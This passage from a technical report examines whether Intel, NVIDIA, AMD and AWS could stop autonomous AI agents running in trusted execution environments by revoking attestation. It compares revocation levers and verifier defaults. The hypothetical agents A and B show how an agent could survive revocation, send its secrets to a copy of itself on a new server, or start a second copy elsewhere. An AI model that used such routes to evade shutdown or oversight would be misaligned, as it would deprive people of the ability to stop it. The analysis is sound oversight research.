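NVIDIA could also revoke a model or provisioner certificate, both of which are higher in the chain. The verifier checks these too, so it would probably reject every GPU whose chain includes the revoked certificate, much as revoking Intel's Platform CA would lead to the rejection of most TDX servers. Waiting for a device certificate to expire is not an option, since the device chain in a sample token that Intel publishes for NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs expires on December 31, 9999.

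### Revoking a driver or firmware version

Each manifest has its own certificate, which NVIDIA can revoke instead. Every GPU running that version of the driver or VBIOS then fails attestation, whoever owns it, until it is switched to a version that NVIDIA has not revoked. This is NVIDIA's counterpart to Intel's TCB recovery, although NVIDIA has no intermediate statuses like "SWHardeningNeeded".

A relying party can tell which part failed. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, an attestation result includes a separate status for the device, the driver manifest and the VBIOS manifest, and a reason for any revocation.

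Switching versions is routine for an ordinary customer but may be much harder for an enclave agent. The host has to update the VBIOS because it belongs to the GPU, but the host can't reach the driver, which runs inside the agent's virtual machine. If the agent's makers have locked themselves out, as TEE_HEE's did, nobody can install a new driver unless the makers wrote the program to update itself. A new driver may also change the measurements that a key management service (KMS) relies on. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control*, part of a reference design for confidential computing, tells operators to update their reference values after a driver change, before they release production keys. An agent that has cut off all its administrators may have nobody to do this.

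NVIDIA could retire an old version by letting its manifest certificate expire, but this would take far longer than revoking the certificate. In Intel's sample token, the certificate for driver 590.48.01 expires in December 2027 and the one for the VBIOS in October 2027.

### Placing a certificate on hold

Revocation is normally final. Certificate standards also allow a "hold", which the issuer can lift later. NVIDIA uses holds to mark the manifests of pre-release drivers, and the attestation result then includes a warning.

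Whether a hold makes a GPU fail attestation depends on the verifier's settings. According to NVIDIA's *Releases*, the change log for NRAS, a GPU whose manifest certificate was on hold used to pass. Since 5 December 2024, it has failed unless the client adds a request header that accepts held certificates. The software for local checks has a similar setting, which is off by default, according to package notes reproduced by Socket, a software-security company.

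NVIDIA could put a hold on a released driver's manifest to suspend every GPU using that driver while it investigated a flaw, then restore them all without issuing anything new. The hold would do little to stop an agent with verifiers sympathetic to the agent, since any of them could choose to accept the held manifest. The documented settings for accepting a hold apply to manifests, so they probably would not help a GPU whose device certificate NVIDIA had put on hold.

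### A day instead of a year

NVIDIA's *API Documentation* includes a sample OCSP response that NVIDIA's server produced on 11 September 2024, with the next update due 24 hours later. A verifier that stored this response could have relied on it for at most a day. A verifier can also rule out old responses by including a random number in its query, as it can with a quote, so that it sees a revocation at its next check.

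NVIDIA can retire a driver for most verifiers overnight, while Intel's default delay for retiring an outdated version is 12 months. The gap is smaller for individual machines because Intel's revocation lists don't have that delay, though a verifier may keep a copy of a list for some weeks.

Verifiers can delay the effect of an NVIDIA revocation by caching OCSP responses. NVIDIA's *OCSP Client* describes a function that stores these responses for a period the caller sets in seconds. An operator who chose a long period could keep using a "good" response after NVIDIA had revoked the certificate.

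Short-lived answers also make the system fragile. If Intel's signing systems failed, existing collateral would typically remain usable for up to 30 days. If NVIDIA's OCSP service failed, stored answers would expire within a day, and a verifier that required a fresh answer would fail immediately. NVIDIA could therefore stop GPU attestation almost everywhere by switching off one service, but this would also cut off its customers.

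### Refusing access

In 2025 NVIDIA announced that all three services would require an API key from 15 August that year. Customers get a key by opening an account, and the key identifies them in each request. But NVIDIA also said in the notice that requests without a key would face rate limits after that date, which implies that the services would still answer them.

The milder version seems to have taken effect. NVIDIA had added authorisation to NRAS in January 2025, but processed requests whether or not they passed it. None of the later releases in its change log, which runs to August 2025, makes a key compulsory. Intel's June 2026 documentation still describes the NRAS key as optional, but warns that without one NVIDIA may throttle requests and does not guarantee availability. According to an undated NVIDIA documentation page, users can list the available manifests without authentication.

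If NVIDIA made API keys compulsory, it could refuse a particular customer, whereas revocation targets hardware or software. That customer would be whoever runs the verifier, which might be a KMS serving hundreds of agents. Cancelling its key would affect all of them, but another verifier with its own account could still accept the same GPUs. Rate limits already give NVIDIA a weak form of this power over anonymous users.

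### Checking without NVIDIA

A verifier can't easily avoid relying on NVIDIA, even if it doesn't use NRAS. Intel's Trust Authority can check GPUs with a local verifier, but Intel explains that this replaces only the call to NRAS. The local verifier still needs manifests and OCSP responses from NVIDIA, which it can't get on a machine with no internet connection.

For such sites, NVIDIA offers Trust Outpost, a cache that customers run on their own premises. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes it as suitable for very large deployments and systems isolated from the internet. Trust Outpost stores manifests and OCSP data, so attestation can continue through a short outage at NVIDIA. But customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to get it, and everything in the cache comes from NVIDIA. If OCSP answers last a day, as in the sample, an isolated site must either bring in new ones daily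 or let its verifiers accept expired ones.

The cache could weaken a revocation only if its operator refused to update it and verifiers accepted the outdated answers. Nobody can use the cache to forge a "good" answer for a certificate that NVIDIA has revoked, because NVIDIA signs the answers.

### Who acts on a failed check

Only the verifier queries NVIDIA in this process. The GPU produces and signs a report, but it doesn't receive a verdict from NVIDIA. According to Intel, the processor's TEE establishes trust in the GPU. The result of the check therefore goes to software in the agent's virtual machine, or to an outside service that requested it.

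Gu and colleagues write that after a successful check, the user "can choose" to put the GPU into its ready state. A careful developer would write the agent to do this only after a pass, but another could apparently leave out the check or have the program ignore the result. If the developer had published the agent's attested code, strangers could read it to see how the agent handles the check.

A key management service can be stricter because it holds keys the agent needs. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* requires attestation to fail before any key is released if collateral is missing or out of date. The design also includes "emergency disablement", which works by stopping key release. For containers, NVIDIA's *Attestation* describes Trustee, an open-source key service that by default withholds secrets from any client without valid evidence from a TEE. An agent may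 need those secrets to download its encrypted software.

In these designs, the KMS operator decides whether to release the key. NVIDIA can make a passing attestation check fail, but it depends on the operator to withhold the key.

### AMD's certificates

AMD's system for SEV-SNP is closer to Intel's than to NVIDIA's. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a technical introduction, describes a chain of three keys. An AMD root key certifies an intermediate key for a family of processors. The intermediate key certifies a Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), which the processor uses to sign its attestation reports. The VCEK depends on secrets fused into the chip and on the firmware versions, so the same chip has a different key after every firmware update.

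A verifier can download the certificates and a revocation list from AMD's key server. AMD can add a chip's VCEK certificate to that list, so that verifiers who check it reject the chip at one firmware version. AMD could also refuse to supply certificates for the chip in future, since each request to the server includes the chip's identifier. Refusing would not affect certificates already saved, but the chip could not prove that it had installed any later update. If AMD revoked an intermediate certificate, verifiers would presumably reject the whole processor family.

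AMD's key server doesn't supply a signed table of good and bad versions, as Intel does with TCB Info. Each verifier sets its own minimum firmware version, so AMD can recommend a higher one but relies on verifiers to adopt it. Raising the minimum can also make old evidence fail. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes certifying a program once and reusing the certificate for later checks. According to the paper, a certificate issued under a version that is later revoked will fail, and somebody must repeat the certification on an updated machine.

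Minimum versions have a further weakness on AMD's Milan processors. *AMD SEV-SNP* describes how researchers used software alone to extract the secret from which a Milan chip derives its keys. With that secret, an attacker can forge a report for any firmware version, including the newest, so raising the minimum doesn't help. AMD would have to revoke the chip's certificates for every version.

Cloud companies can use a different key, the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK), whose certificate does not identify the chip. AMD keeps separate secret seeds for each cloud company that enrols. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of confidential virtual machines in public clouds, this lets customers' workloads move between that company's machines. AMD cannot use a VLEK certificate to single out one chip, and revoking the certificate would presumably affect all the company's machines of the same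 product and firmware version. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) gives these keys their own intermediate certificate for each product, so AMD could reject them without rejecting chip-specific keys.

### AWS, where the host is also the certifier

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated virtual machines on servers it operates, and signs their attestations. AWS has little need to revoke these attestations, because it can stop an agent at once by shutting down the server or closing the customer's account. The agent could not get Nitro attestation from another host, whereas an agent on Intel or AMD hardware could move to a similar machine elsewhere. NVIDIA's attestation service, NRAS, may also depend on AWS. One NRAS error code is for a failure to download a "Nitro Attestation Document", which suggests that the service runs,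 or once ran, its checks in a Nitro Enclave.

The speeds below are for a verifier that checks for revocation at all.

| Company | Lever | Reach | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | Revoke a PCK certificate | One machine in one TCB state | When the verifier gets the new list |
| Intel | TCB recovery | Every machine of the listed types without the fix | Same day for "early" requests, usually 12 months by default |
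| Intel | Let collateral expire | One processor type, or all | Up to about 30 days |
| NVIDIA | Revoke a device certificate | One GPU | Next fresh query, or about a day with a stored answer |
| NVIDIA | Revoke or hold a manifest certificate | Every GPU on that driver or VBIOS version | Next fresh query, or about a day with a stored answer |
| NVIDIA | Close the OCSP service | Nearly all GPU attestation | Immediately, or about a day with stored answers |
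| AMD | Revoke a VCEK certificate | One chip at one firmware version | When the verifier gets the new list |
| AMD | Revoke a VLEK certificate | Probably one cloud company's machines of one product and firmware version | When the verifier gets the new list |
| AMD | Advise a higher minimum version | Every chip below it | When each verifier changes its own rule |
| AWS | Shut down the server or close the account | One server or one customer | Immediately |

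## Does an agent on revoked hardware stop running?

An agent whose machine Intel has revoked keeps running until something else stops it. Revocation changes signed data that verifiers download, but it sends no command to the processor. Intel says TCB recovery aims to let relying parties compare a platform's report with a signed reference and "make informed trust decisions". Revocation can therefore hurt an agent only when the agent needs a relying party to trust its machine. Some agents need this every time the machine restarts, while others may never need it.

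### What a revoked machine still does

If Intel revokes every PCK certificate of a server while an agent is running there in a TDX virtual machine, the processor keeps executing the agent's code and encrypting its memory. The encryption uses an ephemeral key, as Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains, and doesn't depend on Intel's certificates. The agent also stays logged in to its accounts. If Intel revoked the certificates because somebody had stolen the machine's PCK, the agent's secrets may be less safe than they look, but the agent still keeps running.

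A verifier with the new revocation list will reject even quotes the machine signed before the revocation, because they depend on the same certificates. If Intel revoked the certificate behind TEE_HEE's only quote, anyone who checked the quote against current lists would see it fail, even though it was valid in October 2024.

An agent on a revoked server can still pay its rent or buy tokens, unless the smart contract it deals with requires attestation. Ethereum accepts a payment if the signature matches the account and the account has enough funds, regardless of what hardware produced the signature.

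Nous Research suggested that an agent could sign its posts with its wallet key, so that readers would treat only signed posts as the AI's own. Those signatures would still verify after a revocation, but they would show only that whoever held the key had approved the post. Readers had relied on the attestation quote to know that only the enclave held the key.

### Sealed data

A restart wipes the agent's memory, so what happens next depends on how it stored its keys. An SGX enclave can seal them to disk. The processor derives the sealing key from its internal secrets and the enclave's identity. A revocation list changes neither, so the processor will derive the same key after a revocation.

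A TCB recovery is more complicated, because installing the fix raises a security version number (SVN) that goes into the key. Anati (2016), in *TEE*, a talk given for Intel, sets out the rule. Each new SVN produces a new sealing key. A machine with a newer TCB can derive the keys of older ones, so it can still read its old data, but a machine with an older TCB cannot derive newer keys. Intel achieves this with a one-way function, which is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. In simplified form, the key for version *n* − 1 comes from the key for version *n*:

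K<sub>n−1</sub> = f(K<sub>n</sub>)

A machine at version 9 applies *f* once to get the key for version 8, but a machine at version 8 would have to reverse *f* to get the key for version 9.

An agent that sealed its wallet at version 8 can therefore read it whether or not the host installs the update. It loses access only if it seals data at version 9 and the host then goes back to version 8. The program also has to know which version it used to seal the data. A developer named Anandakumar asked about this in *Question on SGX UnSealing after TCB recovery*, and Intel's support staff replied that the standard sealing functions store the necessary information with the data.

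Changes to the agent's own software can matter more. An enclave can seal data so that only the same code can read it, or so that any program from the same signer can. Intel's simplified sealing function uses the signer by default, which lets a new version of a program read the old version's data. This default is dangerous for an enclave agent because a developer who kept the signing key could release a version that prints the agent's secrets. Developers who want to lock themselves out have to seal to the exact code, but then an upgraded agent can't read its old data unless the old version transfers it.

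TDX has no built-in sealing. *Loose SEAL*, a post on Flashbots' forum, describes how a small SGX enclave on the same machine can do the sealing instead, which relies on every TDX processor also supporting SGX. The virtual machine sends the enclave a quote containing a new public key. The enclave verifies the quote, confirms that it comes from the same machine, and derives a key from its own sealing key and the virtual machine's measurements. It encrypts this key with the public key and returns it with its own quote, which the virtual machine verifies.

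So even an agent that keeps its keys on its own machine may need attestation after a restart. If either program checks the other's quote against current revocation lists, a revoked machine will fail the check and the agent will lose access to its disk. If they check only that the signatures trace back to Intel's root, the agent will keep its access. The post leaves TCB recovery unsolved. Its design should keep working if only the virtual machine's TCB status changes, but if the sealing enclave's status changes, the agent would have to recover its data from other machines. The design works only on servers the operator controls directly, because a cloud customer can't ensure that both programs run on the same processor.

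### When an agent needs a new quote

The usual alternative to sealing is a key management service (KMS) on another machine. An agent that relies on one needs a good quote every time it starts or restarts.

A software upgrade often involves a restart. On Phala's cloud, the developer shuts down the virtual machine, supplies the new configuration and starts the machine again by hand, according to Phala's *Upgrade Application*.

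When an agent moves, the new machine has to attest, but the old one may not have to. TDX supports live migration, in which a virtual machine moves without stopping. According to Intel's *TDX Module TD Migration Spec* (2023), a helper virtual machine on each machine takes part in an authenticated key exchange, and the resulting keys protect the agent's data during the move. Whether a revoked machine could take part depends on what the helpers check.

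In NVIDIA's reference design, an agent with its own model must attest its GPU as well as its CPU to get the key that decrypts the model. Once the model is in memory, the agent shouldn't need that key again until it restarts.

An agent needs an attestation quote whenever someone new requests one. But a service that checked the agent last month and kept the connection open may not request another.

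### How dstack releases a key

TEE_HEE ran on dstack, an open-source framework for running ordinary software containers inside TEEs. Phala's *KMS and Key Delivery* describes how the KMS works, and zkSecurity (2025), which audited parts of dstack, traced the startup sequence through the code. On a TDX machine, the sequence is as follows.

1. The host starts the virtual machine, and dstack adds a hash of the agent's configuration to the measurements before it requests any keys.

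2. The virtual machine creates a key pair for an encrypted connection and obtains a quote that contains the public key. Nobody can then reuse the quote with a different key.

3. It connects to the KMS, which runs in a TEE of its own. Each side verifies the other's attestation.

4. The KMS checks the quote's signature and the machine's TCB status with Phala's verification procedure, which uses Intel's TCB Info. It compares the measurements with those of approved software, and may also consult a smart contract.

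5. If everything passes, the KMS derives the agent's keys and sends them over the encrypted connection. They include one key for the disk and another for digital signatures.

6. The virtual machine unlocks the disk and starts the agent.

The agent's own code doesn't run until step 6, so if the KMS refuses at step 4, the agent can't respond by renting another server.

Until early 2026, however, dstack might have accepted a machine that Intel no longer trusted. Rahul Saxena of the security company Bluethroat Labs found that its verifier reported the TCB status but didn't reject outdated or even revoked levels. A developer could add a rule to reject them, but one who relied on the verifier's general "valid" result could have let such a machine through. He also found that dstack's library for checking quotes did not require a genuine quoting enclave. If Intel had marked that enclave out of date,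 some verifiers might not have detected it.

Phala's *dstack Security Update* (2026) reports that the company fixed both problems and found no evidence that anyone had exploited them. The verifier now enforces TCB status by default, but developers need to upgrade their application's contract if they want it to require "UpToDate".

A KMS operator has a good reason to be lenient. Intel calls a status other than "UpToDate" "relatively common" after a recent TCB recovery, so a KMS that accepted only "UpToDate" from the first day would lock out many honest agents.

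Revocation can also affect the KMS's own machine. Since the agent and the KMS verify each other, an agent on a good server might refuse keys from a KMS on a revoked one. *Dstack* (Zhou, Wang and Yin, 2025) reduces this risk by spreading the service over several nodes. In the simpler version, every node holds the whole root key, so the service can continue with one surviving node. In the other, each node holds a share of the key and a set number of nodes must cooperate, which protects the key if somebody breaks into one node. A revocation that covered all the nodes' machines could still stop the service from issuing keys.

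Zhou and colleagues designed the KMS partly to make agents less dependent on chip makers. They object that keys tied to one processor create a single point of failure and let manufacturers become "vectors for censorship or control". Their KMS can give an application the same keys on any approved machine, potentially one from another manufacturer. But this makes the agent depend more on attestation, because a key from the KMS needs a successful attestation at every start, whereas a sealed key may need no outside check. Phala recommends the KMS for production, and local keys for development, testing and single-machine deployments.

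### One revocation, two agents

Suppose two versions of TEE_HEE, both without the feature that released its passwords after seven days, run on separate Intel servers. Each keeps its wallet key and X credentials on an encrypted disk. Agent A seals its disk key locally, using a sealing enclave that checks signatures but not revocation lists. Agent B gets its disk key from a KMS that downloads new revocation lists every day. On day 0, Intel revokes every PCK certificate for both servers.

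| Day | Event | Agent A (seals locally) | Agent B (uses a KMS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Intel publishes the revocation | Keeps posting and can spend its money | Keeps posting and can spend its money |
| 5 | A new service asks for a quote | Sends one, which the service rejects | Sends one, which the service rejects |
| 20 | The host reboots the server | Unlocks its disk and resumes | Gets no key and doesn't start |
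| 25 | The host offers another server, which Intel has not revoked | Can't unlock its disk there | Gets its old keys and resumes with the same wallet |
| 40 | The old server breaks down for good | Loses its wallet and X account | Carries on |

The revocation stops only Agent B, but B is also the only agent still running at the end. When one machine's certificates are revoked, an agent like B has to move to another machine, but it doesn't have to shut down permanently. It would be more serious if Intel revoked the Platform CA, because B would then have trouble finding any multi-socket Intel server to move to and would probably need a KMS that also accepted AMD machines. Agent A would get through the reboot in either case.

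A could also have escaped before day 40 by sending its secrets to a copy of itself on a new server. The new server would have to pass attestation to receive them, which it could do. The old server would have to pass only if the new copy checked where the secrets came from. But A's makers would have had to write this transfer routine in advance, because they couldn't change the program after locking themselves out. B could have avoided its five days offline by starting a second copy elsewhere before day 20.

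The result depends heavily on what I assumed about the checks, so it is worth changing them.

If the KMS had fetched a revocation list just before day 0 and kept it for 30 days, B could have restarted after the reboot. If Intel had used a TCB recovery, and the KMS used the default collateral, B could have kept restarting for about a year, and its host could have fixed the problem at any time by updating. If A's sealing enclave had checked revocation lists, A would also have failed on day 20. It would then have been worse off than B, because no other machine can derive A's key.

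### When Intel approved enclaves in advance

Intel once had a more direct say over what could run. On early SGX processors, an enclave could not start without approval from a special launch enclave. According to Intel's developer manual, the launch enclave creates a token for each new enclave, and the processor won't initialise the enclave without it. The processor recognises the launch enclave by comparing a hash of its signer's public key with a value in a set of registers.

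Whoever controls those registers decides what may run. Christopherson (2020), an Intel engineer, describes machines on which the operating system can read the registers but not change them. The Linux kernel's *x86/{cpufeatures,msr}: Add Intel SGX Launch Control hardware bits* calls this the "rigid" mode, in which the firmware, Intel or some other party has the final say. According to the Fedora Project, an enclave could not load under the old arrangement until its signer was on an allow list. Intel's *Register Your Production Enclave* describes the version in which Intel approves launches from a registered list of applications.

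This was the closest Intel came to a veto over execution, though it applied only when an enclave started. To withdraw an approval, Intel would presumably also have had to get a new list onto the machine. But Intel could have stopped an agent like A at its next restart, even if the agent never dealt with a verifier.

Lutomirski (2017), in *SGX notes from KS/LPC*, told other Linux developers that future processors would have "Flexible Launch Control". This makes the launch-key registers writable, so the operating system can install a key of its choice. The company that manages the hardware can then set the launch policy, and Linux doesn't restrict who signs an enclave. TDX virtual machines don't need Intel's approval either. The TDX module measures the image that the host supplies, and verifiers judge it.

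### Updates that the host has to install

Intel still signs the microcode and the TDX module, which run beneath the agent. Because the module measures each virtual machine as it starts, Intel could in principle write a version that recognised a particular agent and refused to run it. There is no sign that Intel has done this, and Intel would need the host to load that version. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, the BIOS normally loads the module at startup, and the host's operating system can replace it later. The replacement lasts only until the next reboot.

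Intel can use attestation to pressure the host to update. If Intel marks the old module as out of date, a host whose customers require a good status has to install the new one, including any other changes it contains. A host whose only customer is an agent like A could ignore the update.

Ordinary updates can also interrupt an agent. After a microcode update, the fix may already be working while SGX attestation still reports the old version. The EUPDATESVN instruction corrects the reported version without a reboot, but Intel allows it only when the memory reserved for enclaves is empty, to ensure that no enclave from before the update survives. The host therefore has to close all its enclaves first. An agent that sealed its data can start again afterwards.

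Virtual machines can keep running through a TDX module update because the old module saves its state as "handoff data" and the new module restores it. The Linux kernel change *x86/virt/tdx* (June 2026) added the restoring step and explains that existing virtual machines could not run without it. If an update fails and the host responds by setting the module up from scratch, "all existing TDs are lost" (TDs are the protected virtual machines), according to an Intel warning quoted in a patch description published by syzbot, an automated testing service. The module's update log may also run out of room, and the host must then reboot before it can install another update.

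Even after a smooth update, the agent's quote contains two sets of version numbers, one for the module running now and one for the module that was running when the virtual machine started. Only a restart can change the second set. A strict verifier could reject the agent because of those older numbers, and if the agent restarted to update them, it would have to get its keys from the KMS again.

### The host's own switch

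Whoever runs the server can shut down the agent's virtual machine or cut the power at any time, without involving Intel.

The host may be able to make the shutdown permanent. The original SGX design, described in *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing* (2013), includes a value that the machine's owner controls. Changing this value changes every key available to software, which keeps one owner's secrets from passing to the next. On a machine with this feature, a host that changed the value would leave agent A with a disk it could never decrypt. Agent B could still collect its keys from the KMS and restart on somebody else's server.

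## Do the services and people an agent deals with check revocation?

Most services and people an agent deals with never ask for an attestation quote, so they have nothing to check. Those that do may still miss a revocation, depending on their verifier's settings. In at least one common tool, revocation checking is off by default.

### Who asks for a quote

Social networks, exchanges and most web services identify customers by passwords, access tokens or identity documents. X, for example, would have treated TEE_HEE no differently if Intel had revoked every certificate for the server it ran on. An exchange's passport requirement may be a serious obstacle for an agent, but chip makers have no control over that requirement.

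Other parties check once and then rely on the result. A service might examine an agent's quote when the agent opens an account, then issue an ordinary API key that works until somebody cancels it. Unless the service repeats the check, it won't notice a revocation a month later. Even a key management service (KMS) may go a year without rechecking an agent that doesn't restart.

An agent can also present attestation whenever somebody connects to it. dstack, the framework that hosted TEE_HEE, does this by putting a quote in the agent's certificate for TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. According to zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* (2025), the client then checks who issued the certificate, verifies Intel's signature on the quote, recomputes the measurements from a log and confirms that the quote matches the certificate's public key. The audit doesn't list a revocation check, and a client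 that did only these things would connect to an agent on a revoked machine. A client that also consulted a current revocation list would detect the revocation the next time it connected, even if the quote was months old.

Some relying parties leave the checking to a third party such as Intel's Trust Authority. That service applies each new TCB recovery as soon as Intel publishes it, so these relying parties avoid the usual 12-month delay. They still have to decide what to do with a bad result.

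Ordinary people are probably the least likely to check. *They don't care about this* (2026), a field study of enclave software, points out that auditing source code and compiling it to get the right measurement takes more expertise than most end users have. TEE_HEE's followers mostly had to trust somebody else's check, including that person's decisions about revocation.

### Getting hold of the revocation list

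A verifier can detect a revoked certificate only if it has a list that Intel issued after the revocation. It may download the latest list for each check, use a stored copy, accept a copy from the company that runs the server, or check without a list.

Google's open-source tool for checking TDX quotes does not check revocation by default. The user has to turn on two options, one to download collateral from Intel and another to check the revocation lists, and the second works only with the first. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance*, a tutorial for its cloud customers, tells readers to turn on both. Without them, the tool checks that the signatures lead back to Intel, but not whether Intel has since revoked the machine's certificate or marked its software out of date.

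dstack used dcap-qvl, a library in which Phala had rewritten Intel's verification code in another programming language. In mid-2025, zkSecurity found that the library left out revocation checks altogether, so users had none to turn on. It also found that one of Intel's revocation lists already contained several certificates, with "Key Compromise" as the reason. Anyone holding one of those compromised keys could have produced quotes that the library accepted. zkSecurity rated the problem low severity, and Phala added the checks.

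In the earlier example, Agent B couldn't restart after Intel revoked its server's certificates, because the KMS wouldn't release its keys. If the KMS had relied on the old version of dcap-qvl, it would have released the keys and Agent B would have restarted.

A stored list can cause the same failure until someone replaces the list. The list that zkSecurity downloaded was due for replacement after 30 days. A sample verifier distributed with the TEE.Fail attack contained a stored list and kept accepting quotes that a current list would have rejected.

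In December 2025, Intel enlarged the enclave that runs its verification code so that it could handle a long revocation list (Intel, 2025). Older copies may therefore fail when the list is long, though this would more likely block honest agents than let revoked ones through.

Cloud companies sometimes have a good reason to hold back new collateral, because they need time to update their machines. Intel describes how they can get a grace period by downloading the old collateral the day before a change, using it during the updates, and loading the new version before the old one expires, typically within 30 days. Added to the default 12-month delay, this would let a machine without the February 2026 fixes look up to date until about March 2027.

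### What Intel's library decides and what it leaves open

Developers can build Intel's verification library into their software. A program gives the library a quote, a date and, if it has them, the certificates and lists. Intel calls some results "terminal", which means the program should not apply a more lenient rule. For other results, the program can apply its own rule.

| What the library finds | What it returns | May the program still accept the quote? |
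|---|---|---|
| The machine's certificate is on the revocation list | An error | No |
| The machine's TCB level is "Revoked" | A terminal result | No |
| The machine is "OutOfDate" | A non-terminal result | Yes, if its own policy allows |
| Some collateral has expired | A separate warning value | Yes, if it ignores the warning |
| No collateral is available | An error | No |

The library is therefore strict about revoked certificates and missing data, but lenient about old data and missing updates. For strict checking throughout, Intel recommends that programs supply a trusted current time and accept a quote only if there is no error, nothing has expired and the result is "OK". But if a program follows this advice with default collateral, a machine may still pass for a year after Intel discloses a flaw in it.

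The advice also requires a reliable clock. Intel allows programs without one to use a fixed date written into the code, but they then can't detect that collateral valid on that date has since expired. Intel suggests that these programs compare the number of the TCB recovery, or of the revocation list, with a known minimum. Checking the TCB recovery number should work, but checking the list number may be useless. The list that zkSecurity downloaded in June 2025 was numbered 1, although Intel had been issuing these lists for years, so Intel apparently doesn't raise the number each time.

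### Other verifiers' defaults

Phala's library is now stricter than Intel's in one respect. Version 0.4.0 of *dcap-qvl* stops with an error if the TCB Info or the description of the quoting enclave has expired, whereas Intel's library only sets a warning. Phala's library also checks the certificate chains against the revocation lists and rejects any TCB status that it classes as invalid. It returns other statuses as text for the program to judge, so a developer who treats the absence of an error as a pass may accept a machine without reading its status. An optional feature, labelled "dangerous", lets a program alter Intel's version list after the library has checked the list's signature.

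A newer release, Phala Network's *dcap-qvl 0.6.1*, includes a strict policy, but developers have to request it. By default, the library downloads collateral from Phala's own cache, which Phala says gives better availability and lower rate limits. Phala can't forge this data because Intel signs it, but it could choose between the "early" and "standard" versions for everyone who keeps the default. Phala also hosts agents on machines that look better under the "standard" version. There is no sign that it has abused this position, but a relying party that cares which version it gets should choose its own source.

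Other developers set stricter defaults. The quote checker in *aspens 0.6.3*, another software package, accepts only "UpToDate" unless the developer adds other statuses. Oasis, a blockchain whose programs can run in enclaves, sets a minimum recovery number and accepts collateral for 30 days. It also lets an administrator block processor types by their code, so a relying party can exclude hardware that Intel still accepts. The default minimum is fixed in the software, and someone has to raise it after each recovery to keep the rule strict.

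Checks on agents running on AMD processors depend even more on the verifier's own rules, because AMD doesn't publish a signed table of good and bad firmware versions. *AMD SEV-SNP* says a correct verifier should check the revocation list, enforce a minimum firmware version and keep its own trusted copy of AMD's root certificate. It also says the documentation for verification tools doesn't always state these duties. A developer who relied on the documentation alone might leave out the checks that AMD's powers depend on.

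### When "OutOfDate" still passes

A verifier with the newest data may still accept an outdated machine. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* states that developers "generally condition program operations on up-to-date attestation verification responses", but it gives no figures and acknowledges that developers' risk tolerance varies.

A Trust Authority customer can write a policy, such as one that requires "UpToDate". By default, Trust Authority issues a signed token whether or not the machine meets the policy, and the token lists which policies matched and which didn't. A relying party that checks only the token's signature will therefore accept a machine that failed the relying party's own policy. According to Intel (2025), customers have been able to change this default since April 2024 with a setting that withholds the token unless every policy matches.

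Intel's sample policies show how much room there is for judgement. One of them accepts an outdated machine for seven months, counted from the date Intel certified the machine's TCB level rather than from when the machine fell behind. A server with every fix up to August 2025 and none from February 2026 would have been accepted until March 2026, only about a month after the February disclosure.

Another sample policy accepts a machine if every security advisory that applies to it is on an approved list. This suits a relying party that wants to tolerate minor flaws, but it fails if the verifier's list of advisories is incomplete. From the recovery of late 2024 until a release in late 2025, Intel's library could leave out advisories about the TDX module, although it still reported the overall status correctly. A machine with a serious flaw in its module could therefore have passed this policy.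 In August 2026, Intel (2026) issued a security advisory about what appears to be the same kind of omission and rated it medium severity.

### SGX.fail and the Secret Network case

A case from 2022 shows what can happen when a relying party accepts vulnerable hardware. Researchers in the SGX.fail project tested whether ÆPIC Leak, an Intel flaw that lets software extract secrets from an enclave, endangered Secret Network, a blockchain whose nodes use SGX enclaves to keep transactions private. According to The Block's *Secret Network says it resolved risk from Intel hardware vulnerability* (2022), they extracted the network's "consensus seed", which could decrypt every private transaction on it.

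An attacker would presumably have needed only one vulnerable machine that the network accepted as a node. A processor with ÆPIC Leak is still a genuine Intel processor, and the signatures on its quotes are valid. To keep it out, a relying party has to check the machine's TCB status and reject the machine if the status is bad, which works only after Intel has changed the status. In 2022 that could mean waiting for the grace period in Intel's older verification service to end.

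Secret Network says the researchers alerted its developers on 3 October 2022, and that all active nodes had upgraded by 2 November. The flaw was already public when the warning came. Secret Network said no funds were at risk. Privacy is harder to repair, because anyone who had copied the seed before the upgrade could still have used it to decrypt old transactions, which remain on the blockchain.

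Intel has since closed that service. A relying party that requests "early" collateral can now act on the day of disclosure, but one that keeps the defaults waits much longer than it would have in 2022. Secret Network seems to have become more careful. When researchers published two physical attacks on SGX in 2025, WireTap and Battering Ram, Secret Network reported that an earlier upgrade had added protection. It also said that, according to WireTap's website, no other project had done so.

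One network's experience is weak evidence about verifiers in general, and there seems to be no newer survey of how many verifiers check revocation lists or reject outdated machines. *They don't care about this*, from September 2026, is instead about whether outsiders can rebuild enclave software from its source code. The settings described above are defaults, and nobody appears to have counted how many developers change them.

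### The comparison with web browsers

Web browsers have had a similar problem for much longer. A website proves its identity with a certificate, which the issuer can revoke if somebody steals the site's key. Browsers traditionally checked with the issuer through OCSP, the protocol that NVIDIA's verifiers use. If no answer came, most loaded the page anyway. This policy, called soft-fail, prevented a breakdown at one issuer from making thousands of websites unreachable. But it protected users poorly, because an attacker who could intercept a user's connection could usually block the OCSP answer as well. Chrome stopped making most of these queries in 2012 and has since relied mainly on a list of important revocations that Google sends it.

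Similarly, a program that ignores Intel's warning about expired collateral keeps working with old information, so it will miss any revocation made since that information was current.

Verifiers differ from browsers when they can't get any revocation information. Intel's library returns an error if it can't get collateral, and NVIDIA's attestation service returns an empty result if it can't reach the OCSP server. Blocking the answer would help a thief with a stolen website certificate, but a verifier would usually still reject an agent on revoked hardware. The agent's host would do better to supply an older revocation list that hasn't yet expired, because verifiers often accept collateral from the company that runs the server. A website has no such influence over what a browser checks.

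A KMS also has a stronger reason than a browser to be strict. If it wrongly accepts a stolen machine key, it may hand an agent's permanent keys to a thief, whereas a browser that wrongly rejects a website may lose the user to another browser. But a few browser makers can change revocation policy for billions of people with an update, while Intel would have to persuade each attestation verifier separately.

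### One machine, four counterparties

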